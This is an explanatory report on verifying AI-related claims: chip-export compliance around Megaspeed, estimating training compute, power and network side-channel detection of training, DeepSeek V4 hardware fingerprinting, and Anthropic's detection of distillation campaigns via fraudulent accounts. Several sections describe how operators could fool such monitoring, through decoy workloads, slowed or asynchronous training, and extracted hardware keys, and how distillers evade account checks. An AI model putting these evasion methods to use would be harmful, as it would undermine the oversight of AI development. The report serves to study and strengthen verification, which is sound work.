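Who financed Megaspeed's assets is a more important question. They grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but the company's cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going into investing activities in 2024, so it evidently did not pay for most of them with its own cash that year. It may have leased them, bought them on credit or received money from customers in advance, all of which can be legitimate. A seller should have asked who provided the financing, because a customer that pays for servers in advance may also be the one that uses them.

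The list of officers may also have failed to show who ran the company. Khaleej Times cites media reports that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, stopped being managing director in late 2023. But the US government says its investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*, Megaspeed says she left her management position in August 2025. If the later dates are right, a seller that relied on the 2023 departure would have overlooked the person who ran the company for more than a year afterward.

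At least four parties have looked into Megaspeed or promised to:

| Who | Check | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Says it counted the chips; put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025 | No published inventory |
| BIS, with Singaporean law enforcement | On-site end-use check and interview in June 2025 | No published findings; the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation |
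| Malaysia's trade ministry and customs | Examining whether the subsidiary Speedmatrix re-exported chips | No conclusion yet |
| US law firm hired by Megaspeed | Inventory and review of export compliance, announced in November 2026 | None yet |

Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, reportedly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed*, the Malaysian ministry says the company rents space in data centers there and never received the permit that Malaysia has required since July 2025 for exporting such chips. Any export after that date would therefore have broken Malaysian law, but the missing permit doesn't show that one took place. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the prime minister said there was no evidence of Megaspeed-related equipment leaving the country. Megaspeed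 has not disclosed how many chips it owns or which models.

Finding every chip in Malaysia would answer the allegation that Megaspeed smuggled them to China, but investigators would still need rental contracts, payments and login records to check the allegation that Chinese companies used them remotely. They would also have to establish whether the arrangement was illegal at the time. For example, the older control, even as BIS now interprets it, might not have covered a Chinese customer that used less than half of a data center in 2024.

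Nvidia's assurances carry less weight because of a possible conflict of interest. Its board opened an investigation in November 2026 after reports of a close relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, to whom he is not related. Nvidia then announced his resignation and named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии* later reported that Jensen Huang had been reinstated, but this remains unconfirmed. Whoever runs Nvidia, someone without a stake in its sales should repeat the count he cited. The same applies to the inventory by Megaspeed's law firm, since Megaspeed is paying for it.

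### When the data center checks itself

The November rule has a similar problem. Suppliers must find out whether a data center serves restricted customers, and their main source is the data center itself. Renting 800 chips to a Chinese company would bring in $16 million a year at the $20,000 per chip that Gorilla hopes to earn. An operator that wants to keep that income can leave the customer out of its file. An honest operator could also leave out a restricted customer because the renter hid its real owner behind a nominee, and the supplier couldn't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

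A made-up example shows how little the presumption of knowledge might help. Of 100 data centers, 10 secretly serve a restricted customer above the threshold. Two of these refuse to share their KYC records, and eight send false ones. Five of the 90 honest data centers also refuse, because their contracts are confidential. The supplier turns away all seven that refused, leaving 93, of which eight still have a secret customer:

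8 / 93 ≈ 8.6%

The share of operators with a secret customer was 10% before the supplier asked anything. The presumption mostly catches operators that refuse to answer, and a dishonest operator will soon learn to send a convincing file. If an outside auditor then examined the 93 operators and caught six of the eight with a secret customer, two of the remaining 87 would still have one, about 2.3%.

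The auditor should first account for all the chips. If a data center received 5,000 H100s and its customer list covers 3,900, the other 1,100 are enough to exceed the threshold. If the operator says they are idle, the auditor can check that against the electricity meter. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give auditors figures to compare with the operator's.

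Next, the auditor should pick renters at random from the billing system, get their payment records directly from the bank and contact them independently. The auditor also needs to compare the total billed in the system with the total money received, in case the operator bills some customers through another company.

Companies could fairly object to giving suppliers this information on grounds of confidentiality, since a customer list is valuable to anyone who sells computing equipment. The auditor could instead see the full list and tell the supplier only which countries the customers' ultimate parents are from and how much TPP customers from each country rent. BIS could demand the names if it had reason to investigate.

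Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have already asked data-center clients in the region who uses their chips and how they comply with the new rule, according to The Insider, which cites Bloomberg. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A bank that only collects questionnaire answers has to rely on what the client says, as a chip supplier does. But if the data-center operator's customers pay into an account at that bank, the bank can compare the answers with the names on the payments.

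## Checking what a developer says it trains and runs

Even after a data-center operator identifies a renter, it has only the renter's word for what the chips are doing. The renter may say it is running a finished model for its users when it is actually training a new one. AI developers also tell regulators and the public how much computing power went into a model, whether that amount crossed a legal threshold, and which chips they used.

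Ordinary records are enough to test claims about how much computing a developer does, such as the number of operations, but claims about the kind of work are harder to test because two different programs can keep the same chips equally busy.

### Legal thresholds for training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without waiting for a notification.

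The Commission can demand technical documentation that covers the computing power, training time and energy used. It can also test the model or examine its source code. But testing a finished model doesn't reveal how many operations were used to train it, and the Act gives the Commission no routine access to the data centers where models are trained. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the number of operations from their hardware use or from the size of the model and its training data, and accept a 30% margin of error. A developer that honestly estimates 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have already crossed the threshold.

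New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to register with a new state office if they exceed 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The office can check revenue against audited accounts, but it will mostly rely on developers to report their number of operations.

A developer below either threshold doesn't have to file under it. A dishonest developer can therefore stay silent instead of signing a false number, so the authority needs its own rough estimate to know whom to ask.

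### Bounding the number of operations

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilization, the share of peak speed they actually achieve. Take 758 H100s, just over the license threshold for remote access, running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

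At that rate they would need about 386 days to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and almost 11 years to reach New York's threshold of 10²⁶. Reaching the EU threshold in 90 days would take about 3,250 H100s, whose servers draw roughly 4 megawatts. Reaching New York's in the same time would take 32,500 H100s and about 41 megawatts, which is much harder to hide from an electricity company.

Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. The chips can also work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the verifier needs to know which number format the developer used.

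| Utilization | 16-bit: operations in 90 days | 16-bit: days to reach 10²⁵ | 8-bit: operations in 90 days | 8-bit: days to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 772 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 |
| **40%** | **2.3 × 10²⁴** | **386** | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 193 |
| 60% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 257 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 129 |
| 100% | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 154 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 77 |

If the verifier knows only that 758 H100s ran for 90 days, it can't strictly rule out that they performed 10²⁵ operations. But to reach that total, the developer would have needed 86% utilization with 8-bit numbers, far above what large training runs normally achieve.

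The second way to estimate the total is to multiply the model's active parameters (the numbers it uses to process each piece of text) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Comparing the two estimates gives an implied utilization. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run. The model's size and data imply 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ in that time at full 16-bit speed, so the implied utilization is a plausible 35%.

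If DeepSeek had declared twice as much text with the same chip-hours, the implied utilization would have been about 69%, and a verifier should have asked how it achieved that. A very low figure also needs an explanation, although failed runs and experiments can use a lot of chip-hours. A developer that invents all three numbers can make them agree, so at least one should come from someone else.

For rented chips, the provider can report the number of chip-hours, because it bills for them. The 90-day example comes to 1.64 million chip-hours, which would cost about $3.7 million at the $20,000 per chip per year that Gorilla hopes to earn. Reaching 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilization would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $16 million. A developer that declares 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations but has paid data centers $16 million should be able to explain what the other chip-hours were for.

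Electricity use shows whether the chips were busy. Suppose a server draws 8 kilowatts when busy and 2 when idle, both made-up figures, and the developer says its 95 servers were busy a third of the time. The servers should have used about 820 megawatt-hours in 90 days. A meter reading of 1,600 would mean they were busy about 97% of the time. The reading is weaker evidence of how many useful operations they did, because a chip can draw a lot of power while working inefficiently.

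One provider's records put an upper bound only on the computing a developer did with that provider. If a developer trains a model for two months with one provider in Johor, then moves the half-finished model to another provider in Texas and continues there, each provider will have accurate records of only part of the training. To bound the total, the verifier needs records from every provider and an inventory of the developer's own chips.

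### Recognizing the work from power and network traffic

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while inference uses the finished model to produce answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically calculate for a moment, exchange results, update the weights and repeat, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. The provider can measure power and network traffic without reading the customer's data.

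Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how well power draw can identify what a chip is running, using a single Nvidia H200. They measured the power draw with a probe that took 10 million readings a second and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. Weight updates were particularly easy to recognize.

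The 97% is a good result for one chip and an honest operator. It doesn't apply to an operator that is trying to cheat, because Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training as inference separately, on another 680 traces. Even with honest operators, a provider that checked 758 chips once a day would get about 23 false alarms a day if the classifier misread 3% of the traces. Repeating the measurement might not help much if the classifier always misreads the same program.

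A meter for the whole data center is cheaper than a fast probe on every chip, but easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used modeled power traces to test three decision rules on loads that resemble training. Five of the loads involved no training, and every rule classified each of them as training at least 97% of the time. One of the five was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Another load was asynchronous training, in which the chips don't all update the model in step. One rule recognized it every time, but the other two only 59% and 47% of the time.

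A faster probe might not expose a decoy, because the decoy can perform the update that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognizes and then throw away the result. An operator might run decoys to produce so many false alarms that inspectors stop investigating them.

Disguising real training can also require only a small delay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that slowing training by 20% might be enough to make some of these methods misclassify it as inference. In the 90-day example, that would add about three weeks, which a developer hiding a valuable model would probably accept.

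Limiting the network connection is more robust than trying to recognize a pattern. In a method from the same study, an operator shows that a group of chips has too little bandwidth to the outside world to take part in a large training run elsewhere. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, sending one full set of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 19 minutes, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. The chips could still answer users' questions, which needs far less traffic.

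The study considers this one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon, because it works with existing technology and requires little access. But an inspector has to find every cable, and the group must be too small to train a large model by itself. Some training methods exchange updates much less often, so the limit would have to be strict enough to stop those too.

### Training records and protected hardware

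Instead of guessing the work from outside, an inspector can ask the developer to prove what it did. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights in memory that the developer can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training data, settings and saved copies of the model.
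3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and asks for the part of the record that explains each one.
4. The inspector starts from a saved copy, re-runs a short stretch of the training and checks that it leads to the next saved copy.

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original training, but a sample is enough. If the developer divides the 90-day run into 10,000 stretches of about 13 minutes and falsifies 5% of them, re-running 59 chosen at random would probably find a false one, as with servers in a warehouse. This would occupy the same 758 chips for about 13 hours. The inspector has to choose the stretches after the developer has handed over a fingerprint of the complete record. Otherwise the developer could repair the chosen ones before handing it over.

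Running the same training step twice doesn't always give the same numbers, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences, and cheaters can exploit that tolerance. Jia and colleagues tested a related scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Zhang and colleagues soon showed that an attacker could produce a passing record using much less computing than real training takes.

A perfect record of one run also doesn't rule out a second run that the developer never mentioned. Shavit's fingerprints are meant to reveal such a run, because a chip that worked on it would hold a fingerprint that isn't accounted for in the record. Without fingerprints, the inspector has to rely on chip-hours. If the records account for 1 million of the 1.64 million chip-hours in the example, the remaining 640,000 would have been enough for another 9 × 10²³ operations at 40% utilization.

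A simpler method is a signed log, in which the data center's software records which program ran on which chips and signs each entry. Nobody can change an entry later without invalidating its signature, but an operator that controls the software can still sign a false entry. The signature is much stronger evidence if it comes from hardware that the operator can't control.

Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode that is supposed to stop even the operator from reading or changing what runs inside. An auditor first reviews and approves the developer's program. The hardware then measures the program it has loaded and signs the result, using the same kind of device attestation as in a location check. The auditor compares this measurement with that of the approved version. The approved program also has to record what data it receives, because the same training program can produce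 a harmless or dangerous model depending on the data.

However, the operator has plenty of time with unsupervised access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the Intel and AMD processors on which Nvidia's protected chips rely. An operator with those keys could sign a false statement about what its chips were running.

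| Method | Public evidence | Stage | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, bills and electricity | Matches DeepSeek-V3's own figures | Usable now | Leave out a provider or some chips |
| Fast power probe on each chip | 97% accuracy on one H200 with undisguised work | Laboratory test | Reshape the training program |
| Power meter for the whole site | Five non-training loads passed for training in at least 97% of modeled traces | Modeling | Decoys, asynchronous training |
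| Limited network connection | Feasible with existing technology, according to the 2025 review | Design | Hidden cables, less frequent updates |
| Re-running sampled steps | Academic tests, with successful attacks | Design for large runs | Exploit the tolerance |
| Protected hardware | Chips on sale; researchers have extracted keys from the processors beside them | Partly built | Physical attacks |

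Combining several methods would make cheating harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study by Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a flaw in the chips wouldn't stop an engineer from reporting a secret training run. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, so for now verifiers would have to rely mainly on a data center's accounts and staff.

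### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS's remote-access rule already exempts commercial recommender systems based on the kind of work, regardless of how much computing power the customer rents. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples of users and says these systems don't pose the same national security threat.

The definition is narrow. Holland & Knight quotes it as covering systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, based on information such as a user's behavior. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A retailer's model that picks five pairs of shoes for a customer would qualify, but not if it also wrote a sentence about each pair.

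BIS has published separate instructions for the report that the exporter must file, and warns that they may change. The exporter will probably get its information from the data center, which gets it from the renter, so BIS may receive it third-hand.

Suppose a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s in Johor and declares that they run only its recommender. The chips have a combined TPP of 79 million, more than six times the license threshold, so whether the arrangement is legal depends on how the company uses them.

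Detecting training wouldn't distinguish a recommender from a language model, because companies train recommenders too, often every day. Gargiulo and Kulp's result doesn't show that their classifier could tell the two apart. Their power traces should differ in many cases, because traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in enormous tables, which needs a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. But some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models, so their traces may be much harder to distinguish.

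An auditor would do better to start with the data going in and out. A recommender receives a user's recent activity and returns a short list of items, so its replies should be small, and their number should rise and fall with the app's audience over the day. A company that claims to serve 50 million people but sends almost no replies should have to explain the mismatch. The auditor can also ask about large outgoing files, since a finished language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes. Large files are weaker evidence, because a recommender's tables can be just as big.

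The auditor should then review the code and measure the chips' power use while the chips run it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach for inference. The measurement becomes a baseline, and the auditor does another review if later readings differ from it. Companies change their recommenders often, so the auditor would have to update the baseline or get many false alarms.

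These checks have to cover the night, when fewer people use the app and chips are free. If the video company trained a language model on all 5,000 chips for six hours every night, at 40% utilization, it would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is well above the EU threshold, even though the chips would spend three-quarters of their time on the declared use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of H200 recordings with training episodes hidden inside declared inference. Those recordings are close to the test an auditor would need, and a similar set with language-model training hidden inside recommender work would be closer.

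The exemption requires exclusive use, so even a small side job could end it. The renter may also change its plans after filing honestly. The rental contract should therefore require the renter to report any new kind of program before running it, and let the auditor make unannounced checks at times it chooses.

### The chips behind DeepSeek's V4 models

Of these claims, the ones about which hardware a developer used are normally the hardest to check, because outsiders can't inspect the data center and the developer may say nothing. DeepSeek's V4 models are an exception because there is now technical evidence about them as well as an official's allegation.

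In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars Nvidia from shipping to China. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got them. DeepSeek did not respond, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances. Telegraph India and The Straits Times both printed the Reuters report as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, so they count as one source.

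The model was presumably V4, which DeepSeek released that April in two versions, Flash and Pro. Anyone can download the weights of both. In November, Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which analyzes these and other models.

Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers. These depend on a starting number, called the seed, and on features of the chip such as its number of processor cores. B200 and B300 chips have 148 cores, and GB200 and GB300 chips have 152. Training changes the random numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue recovered those traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced them. V4-Flash matched a B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched a GB200 or GB300. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 matched the older Hopper generation,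 which DeepSeek had disclosed using.

A search that large will find some matches by luck. DePue calculates that the strongest lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell, the strongest match ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. Luck therefore doesn't plausibly explain these results, though a mistake in the method could.

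The best evidence against such a mistake is that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. If those 24 are typical, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence). DePue also reproduced the V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip. He ruled out specially configured AMD hardware for that model and considers it very unlikely for the others.

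But creating the starting values takes very little time compared with training. DeepSeek could have created them on one Blackwell server and then trained the model on thousands of chips of another type. It had no obvious reason to do that, and developers normally start a model on the machines that will train it, so it is reasonable to infer that DeepSeek also trained the model on Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs says the fingerprint supports this inference but doesn't prove it.

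The report also estimates how many chips the training would have taken, based on the model's size, the amount of data and a utilization of 35%. Its best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a range from 750 to 6,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, which includes the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match is encouraging, but it is only one check, and the V4-Pro estimate assumes that Blackwells did the training.

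| Claim | Public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips created V4's starting values | Very strong statistical match; 24 correct results on known cases; physical test for V4-Flash | **Strong**, pending replication by another group |
| Blackwell chips did most of the training | Inference from the starting values; an unnamed official's statement | **Moderate** |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | The same official, with no published evidence | **Weak** |
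| Someone broke US export rules | Depends on where the chips were and who supplied them; no reported license for China | **Unresolved** |

The official's statement and the fingerprint appear to be separate evidence, since DePue worked from the published weights. Both indicate that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were. It would be the same if DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, for example, and the legal question would then be much like the one about Megaspeed's remote customers.

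Other researchers can repeat the search on the same weights without DeepSeek's cooperation. But the method may not work for long, because a developer that wants to hide its hardware can now generate the starting values on an older chip before training.

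## Checking who holds an account with an AI model provider

DeepSeek may have hidden its identity as well as its choice of chips. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, accuses it of using Claude through accounts opened under false names.

Developers that sell access to their models have to check their customers, some of whom are rival developers. The same company can therefore have to tell regulators how it trained its models and decide whether to believe what its own customers tell it. Every request passes through the provider's systems, which helps it check customers. But an account can start with little more than an email address and a payment card, so the provider may know a lot about what an account does without knowing much about who is behind it.

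### The copying that Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) notes that most leading providers forbid outsiders from doing it.

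Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the exchanges using network addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata (information that accompanies a request, such as which software sent it). In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity.

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence specific to the case |
|---|---|---|
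| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that led to particular researchers; shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but its post describes the evidence without including the underlying records. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis, although they can check the chip fingerprint in DeepSeek's published weights. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips.

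Liu reports that none of the three companies replied to CNN's request for comment. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* later relayed that they had not answered CNBC's questions either. China's government responded to similar accusations from US agencies in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its Commerce Ministry as calling the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique. In that response, the ministry defended distillation in general but did not explain who opened the accounts.

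Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers outside the companies pointed to a lack of evidence for US claims about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July.

The largest campaign Anthropic has reported came later. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The operators allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a higher figure of more than 151 million exchanges for May through July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts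 Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### What each check establishes

A provider can check an account in roughly this order, starting with the person who opens it:

| Check | What a good result establishes | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live photo | A real person took part | Someone paid to open the account |
| Authority to act for an organization | The organization knows about the account | A company that lends out its name |
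| Ownership | No known owner from a barred country | A nominee, or an employee with a personal account |
| Payment and network | No obvious link to a barred user | A user with a stolen key or a well-hidden connection |
| Linked accounts | No sign that the account belongs to a larger network | A small or well-disguised operation |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company is introducing identity checks for only a few uses. The customer shows a physical, government-issued photo ID to Persona, an outside verification company, and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona does not accept scans or photocopies.

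A genuine passport and a matching face identify the person in front of the camera, but they don't show who is paying that person or what the account is for. A rival developer could pay a student in Singapore to open an account with authentic documents and hand over the password.

The check still makes a large network more expensive to run. Suppose, hypothetically, that each account needs a willing stand-in who charges $20. At its peak, the alleged Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. If each account lasted one day, the stand-ins would add about 2 cents to the cost of an exchange. If Anthropic banned each account after two hours, they would add about 28 cents. The identity check is therefore a much better deterrent when the provider also finds and bans accounts quickly.

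Limiting how often someone can reuse an identity document also helps. In 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations that want to use some of its models through its API. It lets one person's document verify only one organization every 90 days.

**Authority to act for an organization.** Anthropic asks organizations for their legal name, address and registration number, along with one person's identity document. In many countries, anyone can look up those company details in the company register. Anthropic's instructions don't mention proof that the person is authorized to act for the company, such as a letter from a director. If Anthropic doesn't ask for such proof, a stranger with a valid passport could verify an account in the name of a real software firm. To prevent this, the provider could contact the firm independently, as a chip seller should do with an end user.

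Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Since September 2025, its terms have also explicitly excluded companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it doesn't offer its services. A joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned would fall just short of this threshold, whereas BIS's suspended affiliates rule starts at exactly 50%.

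Enforcing the rule requires ownership data, but Anthropic's instructions don't tell organizations to have a list of shareholders ready. Tracing every owner through several countries would be reasonable for a customer that spends millions of dollars, but hardly for 25,000 small accounts. A rival can exploit this by splitting its use among many accounts, or by having its employees sign up as individuals, who have no parent company to trace.

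**Payment and network signals.** If 50 supposedly unrelated customers pay with the same card, a single payer is probably behind all of them, but a provider learns very little when each customer uses a different card. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Most of the 5,380 accounts in a network that Moonshot allegedly used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

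Stolen API keys are harder to deal with. An API key is a password that lets a program use an account, so whoever steals one can use the account of a real company whose name, owner and payment card have already passed every check. In a separate hacking case, Anthropic found that an attacker had used one stolen key for about three weeks. To catch this, the provider has to notice that the account is behaving differently, or the customer has to notice unexpected charges.

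**Monitoring for linked accounts.** Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own. According to Adevărul, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gives two simpler warning signs: an account that sends thousands of questions instead of a few dozen, and a sudden wave of new accounts.

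A provider has to look at groups of accounts as well as individual ones, because it can miss a large operation if it checks only how much each account is used. The figures in Anthropic's letter average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Accounts active on a given day probably sent more, since others had not yet been opened or had already lost access.

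A provider can have good evidence that 5,000 accounts belong together but much weaker evidence of which company wanted a particular answer. When Anthropic banned the first group of accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese technology company. The accounts belonged to a shared proxy service, which resells access by forwarding other people's requests.

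### Published error rates

Anthropic's description of its identity check gives no error rates. The closest public trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics* (2024), tested similar technology. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues had 3,991 people try five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. One system wrongly rejected 10.5% of genuine users, give or take 4.5 percentage points, with no significant differences between demographic groups. Others performed worse overall or treated some groups differently. Persona's rate could be higher or lower. The 10.5% figure also counts only honest people who were rejected, but a provider worried about rival developers needs to know how many dishonest people pass.

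Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new defenses against copying reduced the data harvested by 90% to 99%. These defenses mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is especially valuable for training another model. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract this reasoning, combined with account bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

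Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and it can only count the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method its systems don't recognize, the measured amount would fall even though copying continued. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defenses, and that it expects both sides to keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

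Even a 99% reduction could leave a useful amount of data. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, the 151 million attributed to Alibaba would shrink to about 1.5 million, ten times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can improve a model significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for Anthropic's distillation safeguards. That is low, but at exactly 0.1%, a provider handling 10 million legitimate requests a day would block 10,000 of them. The rate can't be used to judge Anthropic's identity checks.

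### Programs for vetted users

Providers use ordinary identity checks mostly to decide whether someone may have an account. Some also run programs that give vetted users abilities other customers don't get, such as more help with finding security flaws or with sensitive biology.

Anthropic says filtering requests isn't enough in biology because research on a new compound can lead to a medicine or a poison, and a scientist may ask the same questions in either case. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, after considering evidence about both the account and the institution.

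OpenAI has announced programs in both fields. The table compares their terms at launch with Anthropic's ordinary check.

| | Anthropic's identity check | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (February 2026) | OpenAI's life-science program (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant declares | Identity; for an organization, also its name, address and registration number | Identity; a company can request access for its whole team | The research it plans and its safety and security arrangements |
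| What the provider checks | Document and, in some cases, a selfie | The individual's identity; companies apply through their OpenAI representative | The benefit of the research, and the applicant's biosafety and security controls |
| What approval allows | Continued use, or access to certain capabilities | Fewer restrictions on defensive security work | Detailed answers on biology with both helpful and harmful uses |
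| What happens afterward | Anthropic can still ban the account | Usage rules and automated monitoring still apply | The model still refuses to help make weapons |

The life-science program's questions are the most useful, because a passport doesn't show whether a laboratory can store a dangerous sample safely. But a description of planned research is only the laboratory's own claim, so OpenAI would need to compare it with evidence such as the laboratory's funding, past publications and safety permits, and then with what its staff ask the model. A real vaccine laboratory could also employ someone who wants to make a weapon.

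When OpenAI approves a whole team, it relies on the employer to know who its staff are and to remove people who leave. OpenAI could ask the employer for a list of names and check a random sample of the people on it. It could also require each user to sign in separately, so that a whole department can't share one password.

Special programs can also attract the people they are supposed to exclude. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, and it has since strengthened verification for all three. Fraud can do more harm when a program removes safeguards as well as offering a discount or a simpler application.

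A provider could measure how well its vetting works by adapting the experiments on company formation agents. It would hire testers to apply under invented organizations or with real companies' details, without telling the staff who review applications. As with the dummy servers, if reviewers rejected all 59 of 59 test applications, that would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of similar applications get through. The provider should also test honest applicants who have unusual documents, since reviewers could get a perfect score on the first test by rejecting everyone.

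### Privacy and people without documents

Persona, not Anthropic, stores the identity documents and selfies, but Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not use this data to train models. Keeping the images with a separate company reduces what a hacker could steal from Anthropic alone, but it gives hackers another place to steal them from.

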